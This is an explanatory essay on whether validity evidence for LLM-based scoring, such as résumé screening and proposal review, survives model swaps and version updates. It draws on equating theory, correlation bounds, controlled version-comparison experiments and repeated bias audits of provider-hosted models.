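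The requirement that one conversion fit every group is the easiest to check and probably the most revealing. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, note that when two tests are not equatable, the function linking their scores may differ between populations, and they offer two measures of that difference. If the new model is 5 points harsher on group A and 9 points harsher on group B, a single conversion undercorrects group B's scores. Separate conversions would give two applicants with the same new score different results because of their group, which comes close to what the federal guidelines treat as disparate treatment.

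Moses also describes weaker links for tests that are not interchangeable, such as predicting one test's score from the other's. If old and new scores correlate 0.90, the employer can predict an applicant's old score from the new one with a typical error of 0.44 standard deviations, or about 5 points on the old scale. But the predicted old score is just the new score on a different scale. It predicts job performance exactly as well as the new score does, so the validity figure for the old score does not apply to it.

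### A change in how people take the test

Employers have often moved a test from paper to computer. The content and answer key stay the same, but people may perform differently on a screen. Moses's requirement of equal measurement conditions covers this kind of change. The conditions a test developer controls include instructions, layout, timing, aids, the choice of paper or computer, and scoring procedures.

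Because scoring procedures are on that list, a model swap is a change of conditions by the profession's own definition. The comparison with moving a test to computers is still a poor fit, because that move may change what the applicant does but keeps the scoring key, while a model swap replaces the key and leaves the applicant's work unchanged. The analogy suits smaller changes better, such as new serving infrastructure under the same weights, where the judgments should stay the same apart from minor disturbances.

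A model swap is much easier to test than a move from paper to computer. To compare paper with computer, researchers must either split people at random between the two or test them twice and worry about practice and fatigue. Applications don't change between scorings, so both models can score all 1,000 several times. This is also inexpensive. Sunkavalli's whole study took 110,571 model calls and cost about $460.

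### A replacement for a human rater

This is the closest comparison, because a new person reads the same material with the same rubric. Psychologists have established terms for what can go wrong. One rater may be more severe than another, or may let a general impression influence the marks on each criterion.

Models can differ in severity far more than trained people do, though. On essays by American students, two trained human raters differed in average severity by about 1% of the score range, while eleven models spread over 15% to 33% of it. Some of that gap comes from comparing the most and least severe of eleven models with just two raters, but on a matched measure of spread, Sunkavalli still found the models 8 to 15 times as variable. A tolerance set for trained people may therefore be useless for models. An employer can also train a new human rater by going over a few dozen scored résumés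 and discussing disagreements. It can adjust a rented model by editing the prompt, but that creates another pipeline to validate.

An odd preference in a new model also affects more applicants than one in a new employee. If one of ten human screeners is replaced, the newcomer reads about 100 of the 1,000 résumés, so an odd preference affects a tenth of the applicants. A new model reads all 1,000, so its preference affects every applicant.

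Statisticians have begun to write formal tests of whether a model can replace a human rater. *AltRA-Test* (2026) checks whether agreement within a panel drops by more than a chosen margin when a model replaces one of its members. A model that raises agreement passes. In a stricter variant, a model fails if it changes agreement by more than the margin in either direction. Failing this variant shows that the model is distinguishable from a human, but not that it is worse. Researchers can also run the test within each demographic group, although a model's chance of passing in every group falls as the number of groups grows.

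If an employer replacing its model wants a screener at least as good as the last one, the lenient test is the natural choice, provided the employer has a way to measure how good a screener is. An employer that wants to keep relying on its old validity study needs the strict test, because the study covers only the old model's scores. It doesn't support a model whose scores differ, even if they differ because the new model is better.

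### What agreement between old and new scores proves

Suppose the employer scores a year's résumés with both models, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.90. The employer knows that the old scores correlated at 0.30 with job performance, and would like to conclude that the new scores correlate with it at about 0.30 too.

Call the first correlation *b* and the second *a*, and put every variable in standard units. The new score then consists of *b* times the old score plus √(1 − *b*²) times a remainder unrelated to the old score. Performance splits in the same way, into *a* times the old score plus √(1 − *a*²) times a remainder of its own. Multiplying the two and averaging gives

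new validity = *ab* + √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) × (correlation between the two remainders).

The employer's data don't determine that last correlation, which can be anything from −1 to 1. The new validity therefore lies within *ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)), and *When is correlation transitive*, an essay on LessWrong, proves that both ends are attainable. For *a* = 0.30 and *b* = 0.90, the range is −0.15 to 0.69. The algebra thus allows the new score to correlate negatively with job performance even though it correlates at 0.90 with the old score.

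A column on the Good Morning America site retells an example from baseball. Among New York Yankees regulars, players with more triples tended to have more base hits, and players with more base hits tended to have more home runs, but players with more triples did not tend to have more home runs. A likely explanation is that fast runners hit triples and strong batters hit home runs.

With positive *a* and *b*, a positive result is certain only if *a*² + *b*² exceeds 1. When *a* is 0.30, *b* has to exceed 0.954. *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies* (Safer and Watson, 2008) gives the condition for guaranteeing a specified level of correlation. With *a* still at 0.30, an employer would need the two models to correlate 0.995 to be certain of a validity of at least 0.20.

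| Old and new scores correlate | Expected validity if nothing else is known | Mathematical limits | Limits if the remainder correlates at most 0.42 with performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.16 to 0.43 | 0.24 to 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 0.29 | −0.01 to 0.58 | 0.15 to 0.42 |
| 0.90 | 0.27 | −0.15 to 0.69 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| 0.80 | 0.24 | −0.33 to 0.81 | −0.01 to 0.49 |

The worst case is very unlikely. For validity to fall to −0.15, the new score's remainder would have to correlate −0.95 with performance. Whatever the new score reflects that the old one didn't would have to predict poor performance almost perfectly, and no known hiring method predicts performance nearly that well in either direction. The last column of the table caps the remainder's correlation with performance at 0.42 in either direction, the corrected average for structured interviews. With that cap, the range of possible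 validity at *b* = 0.90 shrinks to between 0.09 and 0.45. The cap is an empirical judgment and does not follow from the algebra. A negative correlation is quite possible, for instance if the new model gives higher scores to polished prose and the weaker applicants are the ones using chatbots to write it.

If nothing is known about the remainders, the natural guess is *ab*, here 0.27. *When is correlation transitive* shows that this is the average result when the three variables are otherwise generic. Under this guess, errors accumulate with each swap. An employer that compares each new model only with its predecessor, and finds a correlation of 0.90 every time, should expect a validity of 0.30 × 0.90⁴, or about 0.20, after four swaps. It would do better to keep the validated model's scores and compare every later model with them.

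The employer usually knows more than the table assumes. Suppose the employer runs the *old* model on the same résumés a second time. With a reliability of 0.80, the two runs correlate 0.80, and the table gives limits of −0.33 and 0.81 for the second run's validity. Yet the second run is exactly as valid as the first, because both come from the same procedure and differ only by random error, which is unrelated to performance. So the employer should measure how much of the disagreement between two models is noise by scoring each résumé several times with both and comparing the averages. Only the systematic part of the disagreement can raise or lower validity. Without this step, even very similar models may be unable to reach a correlation of 0.90, since single scores with a reliability of 0.80 will seldom correlate above 0.80.

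All three correlations must also describe the same people. The employer has performance ratings only for the people it hired, who came from the top 300, but it can compute the correlation between the two models' scores for all 1,000 applicants. If the scores correlate at 0.90 among all applicants and follow a bell curve, they correlate at about 0.73 among the 300 the old model ranked highest. Combining the 0.90 with a validity figure from the people hired makes the range look narrower than it is.

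Substituting a machine for a human rater raises the same difficulty. *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning* (Campion, 2025) reviews studies in which machine scores agree with human ratings about as well as human raters agree with each other, at roughly 0.60. If the human ratings correlate 0.20 with performance, that agreement is compatible with a correlation between machine scores and performance anywhere from −0.66 to 0.90. Researchers therefore also checked machine scores against job performance, and found correlations of about 0.20 before corrections.

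Several kinds of evidence would narrow the range after a swap. Experts could read the résumés on which the two models disagree most and judge whether the new model's reasons relate to the job. Rescoring the applications of past hires, whose performance is on record, would replace the limits with a direct estimate, though a rough one with only a hundred hires. The employer should also compare the remainder between demographic groups, because a high overall correlation can hide a shift. With *b* at 0.90, a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations in the remainder is enough to produce the adverse impact in the screener example.

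Some uncertainty will remain. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) propose a sensible rule that if the evidence supports only a range of values, the action has to be justified throughout that range. At a validity of 0.09, the top-scoring 30% of applicants would perform on average 0.10 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.35 at the original validity of 0.30. That might be enough for a cheap first screen, but it would hardly justify adverse impact.

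### Generalizing across models

Validity generalization suggests an alternative. If researchers had validated ten models on the same kind of job and found similar results, an employer might presume that an eleventh would do about as well, much as it presumes that an arithmetic test will work for its bookkeepers. No published standard provides for this, though the statistics would be the same as those used to compare results across workplaces, applied to models instead.

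Some evidence suggests that rules made for a new job could also cover a new model. In Sunkavalli's study, twelve models from four providers had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, even though their average severity differed by up to 219 points. The correlations for any eleven of the models would have predicted the twelfth's fairly well. However, the study compared the models' scores with another reader's scores, not with later performance, and unreliable human scores lower all such correlations.

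The weak point is that language models are less independent of one another than insurers and banks, which differ for mostly unrelated reasons. Models learn from heavily overlapping collections of public text, and developers often train one model on the output of another, so ten models may share the same mistake about résumés. Mukundan and colleagues point out more generally that several indicators can agree because they have the same institutional bias, so their agreement counts as evidence only when accompanied by an explanation of why they measure the right thing.

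A rough calculation shows how much correlation between models could matter. Suppose ten models have an average validity of 0.30 on some job, with a standard deviation of 0.08 after removing sampling error. If they were independent draws, there would be an 80% chance that the next model's validity lay between about 0.19 and 0.41. Now suppose the models' departures from the true average correlate 0.5 with each other. The ten then give no more precise an estimate of that average than 1.8 independent models would. They also resemble one another more than models in general do, so their standard deviation of 0.08 understates the one for models in general, which would be 0.11. For a new model from outside their family, the 80% range widens to between 0.12 and 0.48.

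A meta-analyst can treat the next bank as one more draw from the population of banks. The next model can't be treated that way, because models are released in sequence and each new one differs from its predecessors in the direction of whatever its developers have just changed. Past changes are a poor guide to that direction. In the Brazilian study, one update of Claude Sonnet made scores 45 points more lenient, and the next made them 133 points harsher. Zhang and Yang tested the common belief that newer models are stricter and found that two of three replacements were more lenient. They don't propose a new rule, because three transitions are too few to generalize from.

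## Controlled experiments that replace only the model

When an employer's results change after a model swap, the applicants or the job may have changed too. Zhang and Yang avoided this problem by having the old and new versions of a model score the same research proposals with the same prompt. They ran fixed copies of models with published weights, so no provider could alter either version during the experiment.

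The experiment compared three pairs of neighboring versions: Qwen 3.5 with 3.6, Gemma 3 with 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 with 3.2. The Qwen and Mistral updates kept the model the same size, while Gemma grew from 27 to 31 billion parameters. The 348 proposals were adapted from submissions to machine-learning conferences between 2022 and 2026, and human reviewers had already rated their soundness and identified flaws in them. Of these proposals, 48 served as anchors, a fixed reference set for comparing versions, which included 12 sound and 12 flawed proposals. The other 300 made up the pool.

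Zhang and Yang locked the prompts and the analysis code before each of the experiment's six stages. For the main results, this kept them from choosing an analysis after seeing the scores, when researchers can usually find one that makes an update look harmless or harmful. The 14,882 model calls also include smaller tests on models hosted by OpenAI and DeepSeek.

### A shifted scale, a changed order and lost resolution

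In Zhang and Yang's weighted-sum model of a judge, an update can independently change the offset, the weights or the final conversion into a score.

If only the offset changes, the scale shifts but the order stays the same, so the résumé screener's correlation of 0.30 with job performance would hold almost exactly. If the weights change, some applicants overtake others, and the 0.30 describes a ranking that the employer no longer uses. If the final conversion flattens, the model loses resolution and gives nearly everyone the same score. That leaves almost nothing to correlate with performance, however good the model's underlying assessments are. (The paper also proposes a test of about 200 calls for telling these failures apart before deployment.)

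Each of the three updates came closest to failing in a different way. In the table, separation is the difference between the average scores of the sound and flawed anchors, in standard deviations. Turnover is the share of the top 30% that changed.

| Update | Change in average score, pool | Separation, old → new | Top-30% turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 1.88 → 3.17 | 37% |
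| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.11 SD stricter, possibly zero | 1.00 → 3.92 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 0.73 → 0.24 | 59% |

The change in Qwen's scoring was mostly a shift in scale. Its scores became about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient on both the anchors and the pool, which would be about 4 points for a screener whose scores have a standard deviation of 12.

The evidence that the new version of Gemma is stricter is only suggestive. It was 0.30 standard deviations stricter on the anchors, but that result was not statistically significant after correcting for testing eleven hypotheses, and the difference on the pool could easily be zero. However, its ranking changed a great deal.

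The new version of Mistral distinguished less between proposals than the old one, giving 93% of the 300 the same score. At most 21 proposals can have scored higher, so tie-breaking decided at least 69 of the 90 places in the top 30%. Drawing all 90 places at random would have produced a turnover of about 70%, not much more than the 59% that Zhang and Yang observed.

The new Mistral processed the content of the proposals, writing a specific rationale for each one. When asked to list defects without giving a score, it listed slightly more for flawed proposals than for sound ones, which its predecessor did not. It failed at turning its assessment into a score. Changing the temperature setting made no difference, but rewording the rubric restored part of the spread, raising it from 0.31 points to 0.53, compared with 0.94 for the old version. Recruiters who read a sample of the model's explanations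 would probably have found them sensible. A reliability check could also have missed the problem, because only about 3% of the new version's top 30% changed when it scored the pool twice.

### What the average hides

Average scores don't show which proposals a new model rates higher or lower than the old one did. The new Gemma was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than the old version on the third of the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, but 0.20 more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 on the top third. These changes nearly cancel out, so an auditor who compared only the averages would have missed how differently the two versions treated weak and strong proposals.

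This change was probably an improvement. The new Gemma's scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five models. An employer can therefore lose its validity evidence through an update that improves its screener.

If the same turnover occurred in the résumé screener, between 111 and 177 of the 300 interviews would go to different people. But much of that would happen without any update. When Zhang and Yang ran each Qwen version twice, 24% of the top 30% changed between runs of the old version and 29% between runs of the new one. At those rates, the screener would give more than 70 of its 300 interviews to different people on a second run. Beyond this run-to-run variation, the update added 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

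Those increments fit the main results for Qwen but not for the other two pairs. Adding them to the normal variation gives a total turnover of about 52% for Gemma and 34% for Mistral, whereas the main results are 39% and 59%. Zhang and Yang do not reconcile these figures. For Mistral, the total must depend heavily on how one breaks ties. A safer finding is that every update changed the ranking more than a repeat run did, which also holds for a measure that uses the whole ranking instead of the top 30%.

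### Giving both versions the same facts

A newer model may score differently because it knows more. If so, giving both versions the same information should bring their scores closer together. Zhang and Yang had a model from another family extract five or six neutral facts from each proposal, then gave both versions the proposal with the same list attached. Across 128 proposals scored by the Qwen and Gemma pairs, this narrowed the gap by only 0.06 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.16.

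A longer prompt could change the scores regardless of its content, so the experiment also included placebo lists. These had the same form as the real lists but contained only general facts about the research field, such as what reinforcement learning is. The placebo lists narrowed the gap by 0.17 standard deviations for Qwen and 0.11 for Gemma, somewhat more than the real facts did. Any small effect of the real facts therefore seems to come from adding a list rather than from its contents.

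This rules out a lack of basic facts as the main explanation, but not a lack of expertise. The neutral facts covered only about 5% of the flaws reviewers had identified. Lists of actual defects covered 29%. These lists seemed to help with Qwen, but the effect disappeared in a preregistered replication with Mistral. Nobody has yet repeated the test with expert-written evidence.

Zhang and Yang also tested the effect of attaching a list of defects from a different proposal. The old Qwen lowered its scores for sound proposals by 0.95 points, and the new one by only 0.30. An update might similarly affect any pipeline that adds notes to a case, for example by changing how much recruiters' comments count when an employer attaches them to résumés.

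### Why recalibration cannot restore the ranking

Suppose a judge rates evidence and novelty, and an update changes their weights from 50% each to 80% and 20%.

| Proposal | Evidence | Novelty | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| C | 5 | 8 | 6.5 | 5.6 |

A and B tied under the old weights but have different scores under the new ones, so no conversion of the old scores can give both their new scores. C used to rank above A and now ranks below it, so no order-preserving conversion can reproduce the new ranking. Zhang and Yang prove that, if the proposals are varied enough, an order-preserving conversion exists only when the new weights are the old ones multiplied by a common positive factor.

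Recalibrating with a linear conversion fitted to 80 proposals typically removed 81% of Qwen's average gap but only 25% of Gemma's. Even when fitted to the 220 proposals in the main comparison, the conversion removed less than 8% of the variation in the gap between proposals. For Qwen, this small reduction is weak evidence against recalibration, because most of the variation was noise that did not recur when the models scored the proposals again. Gemma's gaps did recur, with a correlation of 0.81 between the two rounds, so the conversion missed a real change for Gemma.

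### Different findings behind a stricter score

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) compared two versions of Claude Opus as reviewers of the same 183 conference submissions. Opus 4.6 rated 62% of them worth accepting, and Opus 5.5 only 10%. On a separate set of 57 papers, the two versions' rankings still correlated at 0.73, and if each version had picked its top 30%, about 12 of the 17 papers would have been the same. Changing the version would thus have altered far more decisions under a fixed cutoff than under a top-30% rule.

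Adding an explicit standard to the prompt didn't help. When Guo told both versions that about 30% of submissions are accepted and asked them to rate accordingly, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of a small sample and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

Guo then removed the ratings from the written reviews and had each version rate both its own reviews and the other version's. Replacing the old version's reviews with the new version's lowered the acceptance rate by 35 percentage points on average. The drop was the same when a third model rated the reviews. Rewriting the reviews in neutral language reduced the drop to 24 points. The rewritten Opus 5.5 reviews listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6, and a checking model found that the papers' text supported more than 80% of the weaknesses listed by each version. This suggests that the new version found more to criticize, rather than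 only marking the same faults more harshly.

Zhang and Yang found something similar when they had another model compare the two versions' rationales. Among proposals whose score moved by at least a point, the substance of the assessment stayed the same in 46% for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. This is a problem for an employer that relies on content evidence, because the new version may find different things in the same résumé even though the rubric hasn't changed.

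### Predicting which cases get worse

If an employer could tell which cases an update had harmed, it could send only those to a human or back to the old model. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for a signal that would identify such cases, which they defined as questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one answered incorrectly. They tested six pairs of open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families on six benchmarks covering multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming.

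Such losses were common even when average accuracy rose. On one set of mathematics problems, the new version of Mistral was 1.8 percentage points more accurate than the old one, yet it failed 248 of the 449 problems the old one had solved. On the larger multiple-choice test, five updated models each got wrong between 25% and 29% of the questions their old versions had answered correctly, though some of those correct answers must have been lucky guesses.

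Some signals come from a single version of the model, such as its confidence in its answer, the margin between its two leading options, and how widely its attention is spread over the text. Others compare the two versions by measuring how far the probabilities of possible answers have shifted, how much more likely a given answer is under one version than the other, and how far the model's internal representation of the text has moved. Sheng and Lu scored each signal by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen lost answer as riskier than a randomly chosen kept one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect signal would score 1.

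Among multiple-choice questions the old model was known to have answered correctly, the new model's confidence was the best predictor, with a score of 0.82 to 0.85 on the larger test. Deployers rarely know which questions those are, and without that knowledge the score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. On harder mathematics and on programming, signals that compare the two versions more often improved the prediction, but the best signal varied from update to update. Combining several signals seldom beat the best single one.

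Sheng and Lu also simulated sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. In three trials with comparison signals, accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points in one, stayed the same in another and rose by 1.8 points in the third. Sending a case back can discard a correct answer from the new model. Sheng and Lu also chose the signals after seeing the results, so these figures probably overstate the benefit.

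They conclude that no signal works for every task and update. The résumé screener would be an even harder case. Most of these signals require access to the model's internals, which an employer that rents a model usually lacks. The employer can easily run both models to see whose score changed, but a résumé has no answer key to show whether the change was a mistake.

### Replacing the evaluator altogether

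When results change after the judge is replaced, accuracy alone cannot show whether the new judge is more capable, has a different bias or does better on certain kinds of cases. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) call this "evaluator-replacement ambiguity" in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. They studied the problem on four datasets of human judgments, using Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and successive releases of MiniMax.

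Only the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size gave a robust improvement, and only on two of the four datasets. On one of them, accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. None of the nine differences between consecutive MiniMax releases was statistically significant. The better judges were also less biased, but the latest MiniMax model still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when Yang and colleagues reversed the order of the two answers it was comparing.

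The MiniMax result doesn't show that those releases are interchangeable. The test compares the number of verdicts that improved with the number that got worse, so it would show no change if a new judge corrected 50 verdicts and got 50 others wrong that had been right. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) directly counted the grades that went from right to wrong when models graded how relevant a passage is to a search query. Moving from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 raised agreement with human graders but turned 5.7% of the grades from right to wrong.

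Whether an update improved agreement with human grades also depended on the prompt. On one dataset, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement from 56% to 36% under a prompt that asked for a grade directly. The same change raised it from 39% to 45% under a prompt that worked through a list of questions.

Switching providers can be riskier than upgrading. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) used five models to compare answers from nine chatbots, and the resulting rankings correlated between 0.17 and 0.89 with the ranking from human votes. These correlations are rough because there were only nine chatbots, but a model's capability was clearly a poor guide to how well it matched the voters. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched them better than the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5. Among Zhang and Yang's open-weight models, replacing one family with another changed between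 40% and 77% of the top 30%.

### From proposals to applicants

The results can change with the task as well as the model. Zhang and Yang gave the same three model pairs 48 pieces of computer code to review, half of them with a planted bug. The new Mistral, which had been nearly useless on proposals, separated good code from bad almost as well as its predecessor. It was 0.79 standard deviations more lenient, but it gave no single score more than 31% of the time. Qwen's shift toward leniency on proposals was the most robust in the study, but it showed no detectable shift on code. An employer therefore can't tell from tests on another kind of document whether an update is safe for résumés.

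The size of the change might also differ between research proposals and résumés, because models may have seen published proposals, or the papers that grew out of them, during training. The new Qwen recognized 29% of the proposals and the old one 12%, and the gap between the versions was larger for recognized proposals. Most applicants' résumés are presumably less familiar. Sunkavalli's practice essays are closer to what an employer scores, since they are ordinary people's work, and all five version changes in that study altered severity. The harshest update, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, also lowered exact-scale agreement with the human scores from 0.36 to 0.25, while the correlation with them went from 0.51 to 0.53. The update seems to have shifted the scale but kept about the same amount of valid information in the ranking.

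Three pairs of models are far too few to estimate how often an update changes the order or loses resolution. The experiments on proposals and essays also lack a later outcome for the scores to predict. They compare the model with human judges, whose own ratings may be poor predictors. Guo has registered tests of whether the models' rankings predict the conference's acceptance decisions, which are due on 16 December 2026. Those decisions will come after the models' scores, but they too are judgments about papers, whereas the screener has to predict a new hire's job performance after a year.

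## Repeated audits of models served by providers

Zhang and Yang had copies of both the old model and its replacement, so they could test them side by side. An employer that uses a provider's model has no copy, and the old version may be gone after a change. If it is, the employer can only compare the new model's answers with saved ones. Researchers have repeated audits of commercial models this way since 2023.

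### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In the best-known example, now mainly of historical interest, Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave eight tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, 2023). GPT-4's results changed sharply on most of the tasks.

| GPT-4's result | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Told prime numbers from composite ones correctly | 84% | 51% |
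| Answered opinion-survey questions | 98% | 22% |
| Answered sensitive questions directly | 21% | 5% |
| Wrote code that ran as returned and passed its tests | 52% | 10% |
| Matched the right answer to multi-step research questions | 1% | 38% |
| Answered medical licensing questions correctly | 87% | 82% |

GPT-3.5 instead improved on prime numbers, from 50% to 76%. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very difficult to tell in general whether either model was getting better or worse, although some journalists had asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

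Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that people were mistaking changed behavior for lost ability. They argued that a model gets its abilities from expensive initial training, while cheaper later training affects when it displays them. The code result fits this argument well. In June, GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, they found that the share of correct programs had risen from 52% to 70%.

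The measured change in accuracy at identifying prime numbers depended on which numbers the researchers tested. Chen and colleagues at first tested only primes and reported that accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so both were about equally bad at the task. Chen and colleagues then added composites of their own and got the accuracies of 84% and 51% shown in the table.

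The two sets of composites differ in difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a prime factor below 30, but roughly 95% of composites in the range Chen and colleagues sampled have one. The March version apparently recognized easy composites, such as even numbers, and missed hard ones. The same two versions therefore showed a collapse, a moderate drop or hardly any difference, depending on the test cases. An employer that audited its screener only with unusually strong résumés could be misled in the same way.

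For an employer, the distinction between behavior and ability matters mainly when the pipeline needs repair. If the repair requires a new prompt, the employer also needs new evidence that the pipeline is valid. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn that changes in behavior can break products built on these models.

The 2023 comparison tested two dated snapshots of GPT-4 with separate identifiers, so it did not detect a silent change, although later papers sometimes cite it as if it had. For example, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) write in *Test Before You Deploy* that GPT-4's code deteriorated "without any version change". OpenAI had also given developers two weeks' notice, in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), that the plain name `gpt-4` would move to the new version on 27 June. Detecting a change behind a single dated identifier requires testing that identifier repeatedly.

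### The same identifier a year later

Facchini did this with a decision that resembles hiring. A language model played a venture capitalist, read a short pitch for a startup, and decided whether to invest and how many euros. The pitch stayed fixed, while the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. The 36 names included six from each of six groups (White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish and Roma), and half were female. Founders had attended either an elite university (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). Pairing each name with each university gave 216 founders. Each model judged every founder 25 times, for 5,400 calls per run.

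Facchini ran the audit on 14 September 2025, 14 September 2026 and 18–19 October 2026. The three rounds made 248,400 calls to models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic. The main measure is the elite premium, which is the average amount for founders from elite universities minus the average for other founders, divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. A refusal counts as zero euros. Facchini chose the premium because it was large enough to track, and does not claim that it is unfair, since it might have some economic justification.

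Of the four models in the 2025 round, only GPT-4.1 was still available under its old identifier a year later. Its elite premium had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37, or from about €17,000 to €13,000. A premium of 0.30 for French names over White American ones had disappeared, and the penalty for a Chinese rather than an American university had shrunk from 0.24 to 0.10. The overall pattern across nine such contrasts had changed (joint test, *p* = 0.005).

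However, the data do not establish any of the nine changes on its own. The 5,400 calls cover only 36 names. If the model happens to favor "Jeanne Bernard", the 150 calls with that name all reflect that preference and are weak evidence about French founders in general. Facchini therefore tested each change twice, once treating every call as separate evidence and once at the level of names, and corrected both tests for the number of contrasts. For the elite premium, the corrected *p*-value is 0.029 by calls but 0.585 by names. For French names, it is below 0.001 by calls and 0.13 by names.

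The joint test can still be significant, because several moderate changes may be unlikely to occur together by chance even if none stands out on its own. But its *p*-value probably overstates the evidence. The test uses the standard F distribution, which can exaggerate significance when a test covers nine effects and only 36 names, whereas the name-level tests of single changes use a more cautious bootstrap. Facchini also settled on the hypothesis after collecting the data from both dates.

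An exploratory breakdown suggests that nearly all of the decline in the elite premium came from the gap between founders from Harvard and Utah, which fell from €29,269 to €17,629. The gaps for the British and Chinese pairs barely changed.

The prompts were identical, but the answers don't show whether version drift or product drift caused the change. Comparing two dates a year apart also can't show when a change happened, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) notes that existing audits cost too much to repeat at regular intervals. The 2025 responses did not include the name of the model that produced them, so Facchini relies on the saved collection code to show that it was GPT-4.1. OpenAI will shut that snapshot down on 14 January 2027, after which outsiders will no longer be able to repeat the audit.

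### Five weeks as a yardstick

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, to separate real change from run-to-run variation. Chen and colleagues ran a small version of this test in 2023. They found that 27% of GPT-3.5's survey answers changed between the March and June versions. When each version answered the survey twice, only 2.8% of answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version.

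Facchini compared the changes over one year with the changes over the five weeks before the October run. GPT-4.1's elite premium was 0.37 at the start of those five weeks and 0.38 in October, so the one-year change was about ten times the five-week change. For French names, it was about four times as large. For female founders and Latinx names, the two changes were about equal, so ordinary variation could explain the one-year changes.

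The ratio of ten is partly due to chance. Judging by the width of Facchini's confidence intervals, two runs of an unchanged model would typically differ by 0.03 or 0.04, so a difference of 0.01 was unusually small. The one-year change is a little under three times that typical difference. Some services also vary more from date to date. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) reports tests of Gemini 3 Flash with identical settings on four dates about two weeks apart. At low reasoning effort, the model's accuracy ranged from 71% to 87%. A single repeat can easily miss swings of that kind.

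GPT-4.1's steadiness over five weeks also doesn't reliably predict how other models behave. The elite premium of Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 between September and October, although the model's identifier did not change. Unlike any of GPT-4.1's one-year changes, this increase survived correction at the level of names (*p* = 0.009). The share of Claude's answers that offered exactly €420,000 rose from 5% to 28%. GPT-5.6 Sol's premium halved, from 0.34 to 0.17, but that change did not survive correction, and the premium had already moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of the September run. The models from Mistral and DeepSeek showed no change that survived correction.

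The Claude result is the clearest sign in these audits that a model can change under a fixed name, but it also shows a weakness in using a repeat run to estimate ordinary variation. Anthropic could have changed how it served the model during those five weeks, in which case the repeat measured a real change instead. Facchini ran only one repeat per model and cannot distinguish the two. Several runs close together would have given a better estimate of ordinary variation.

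### Successors with the same preference

The other three models from 2025 were no longer available. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and Together AI, the platform through which Facchini called DeepSeek's model, had withdrawn it from that service. Facchini compared each of the four original models with its provider's successor.

| Original → successor | Elite premium (standard deviations) | Elite premium (euros) | Time between runs |
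|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 → GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.37 → 0.34 | 12,966 → 24,987 | Same day |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → 3.7 Flash | 0.42 → 0.41 | 32,141 → 21,051 | One year |
| DeepSeek V3.1 → V4 Pro | 0.24 → 0.77 | 31,421 → 75,055 | One year |
| Mistral Large 2411 → 2512 | 0.23 → 0.51 | 24,084 → 19,691 | One year |

The premium was positive in all 16 runs of the original pitch across ten models, ranging from 0.17 to 0.88. But in all four pairs, the successor's overall pattern of preferences differed significantly from its predecessor's.

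Whether the elite premium grew can depend on the unit. Mistral's premium more than doubled in standard deviations but fell in euros, because the new model's amounts varied much less. Standard deviations are the better guide for an organization that ranks cases and accepts the top 30%, because the effect of a gap on the ranking depends on how spread out the scores are. Euros matter more for a fund that pays out the amounts.

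DeepSeek's premium for founders from elite universities shifted from the amount they received toward their chance of being funded. The original model funded about 62% of elite founders and 56% of the others, and the elite founders it funded received €30,435 more on average. Its successor funded about 91% and 57%, with a difference of only €9,403 among the funded. An auditor who looked only at the amounts for funded founders would have reported that the gap had shrunk by two-thirds, when the overall gap had more than doubled. An employer could make the same mistake by comparing only the scores of interviewed candidates after a model swap that changed who got an interview.

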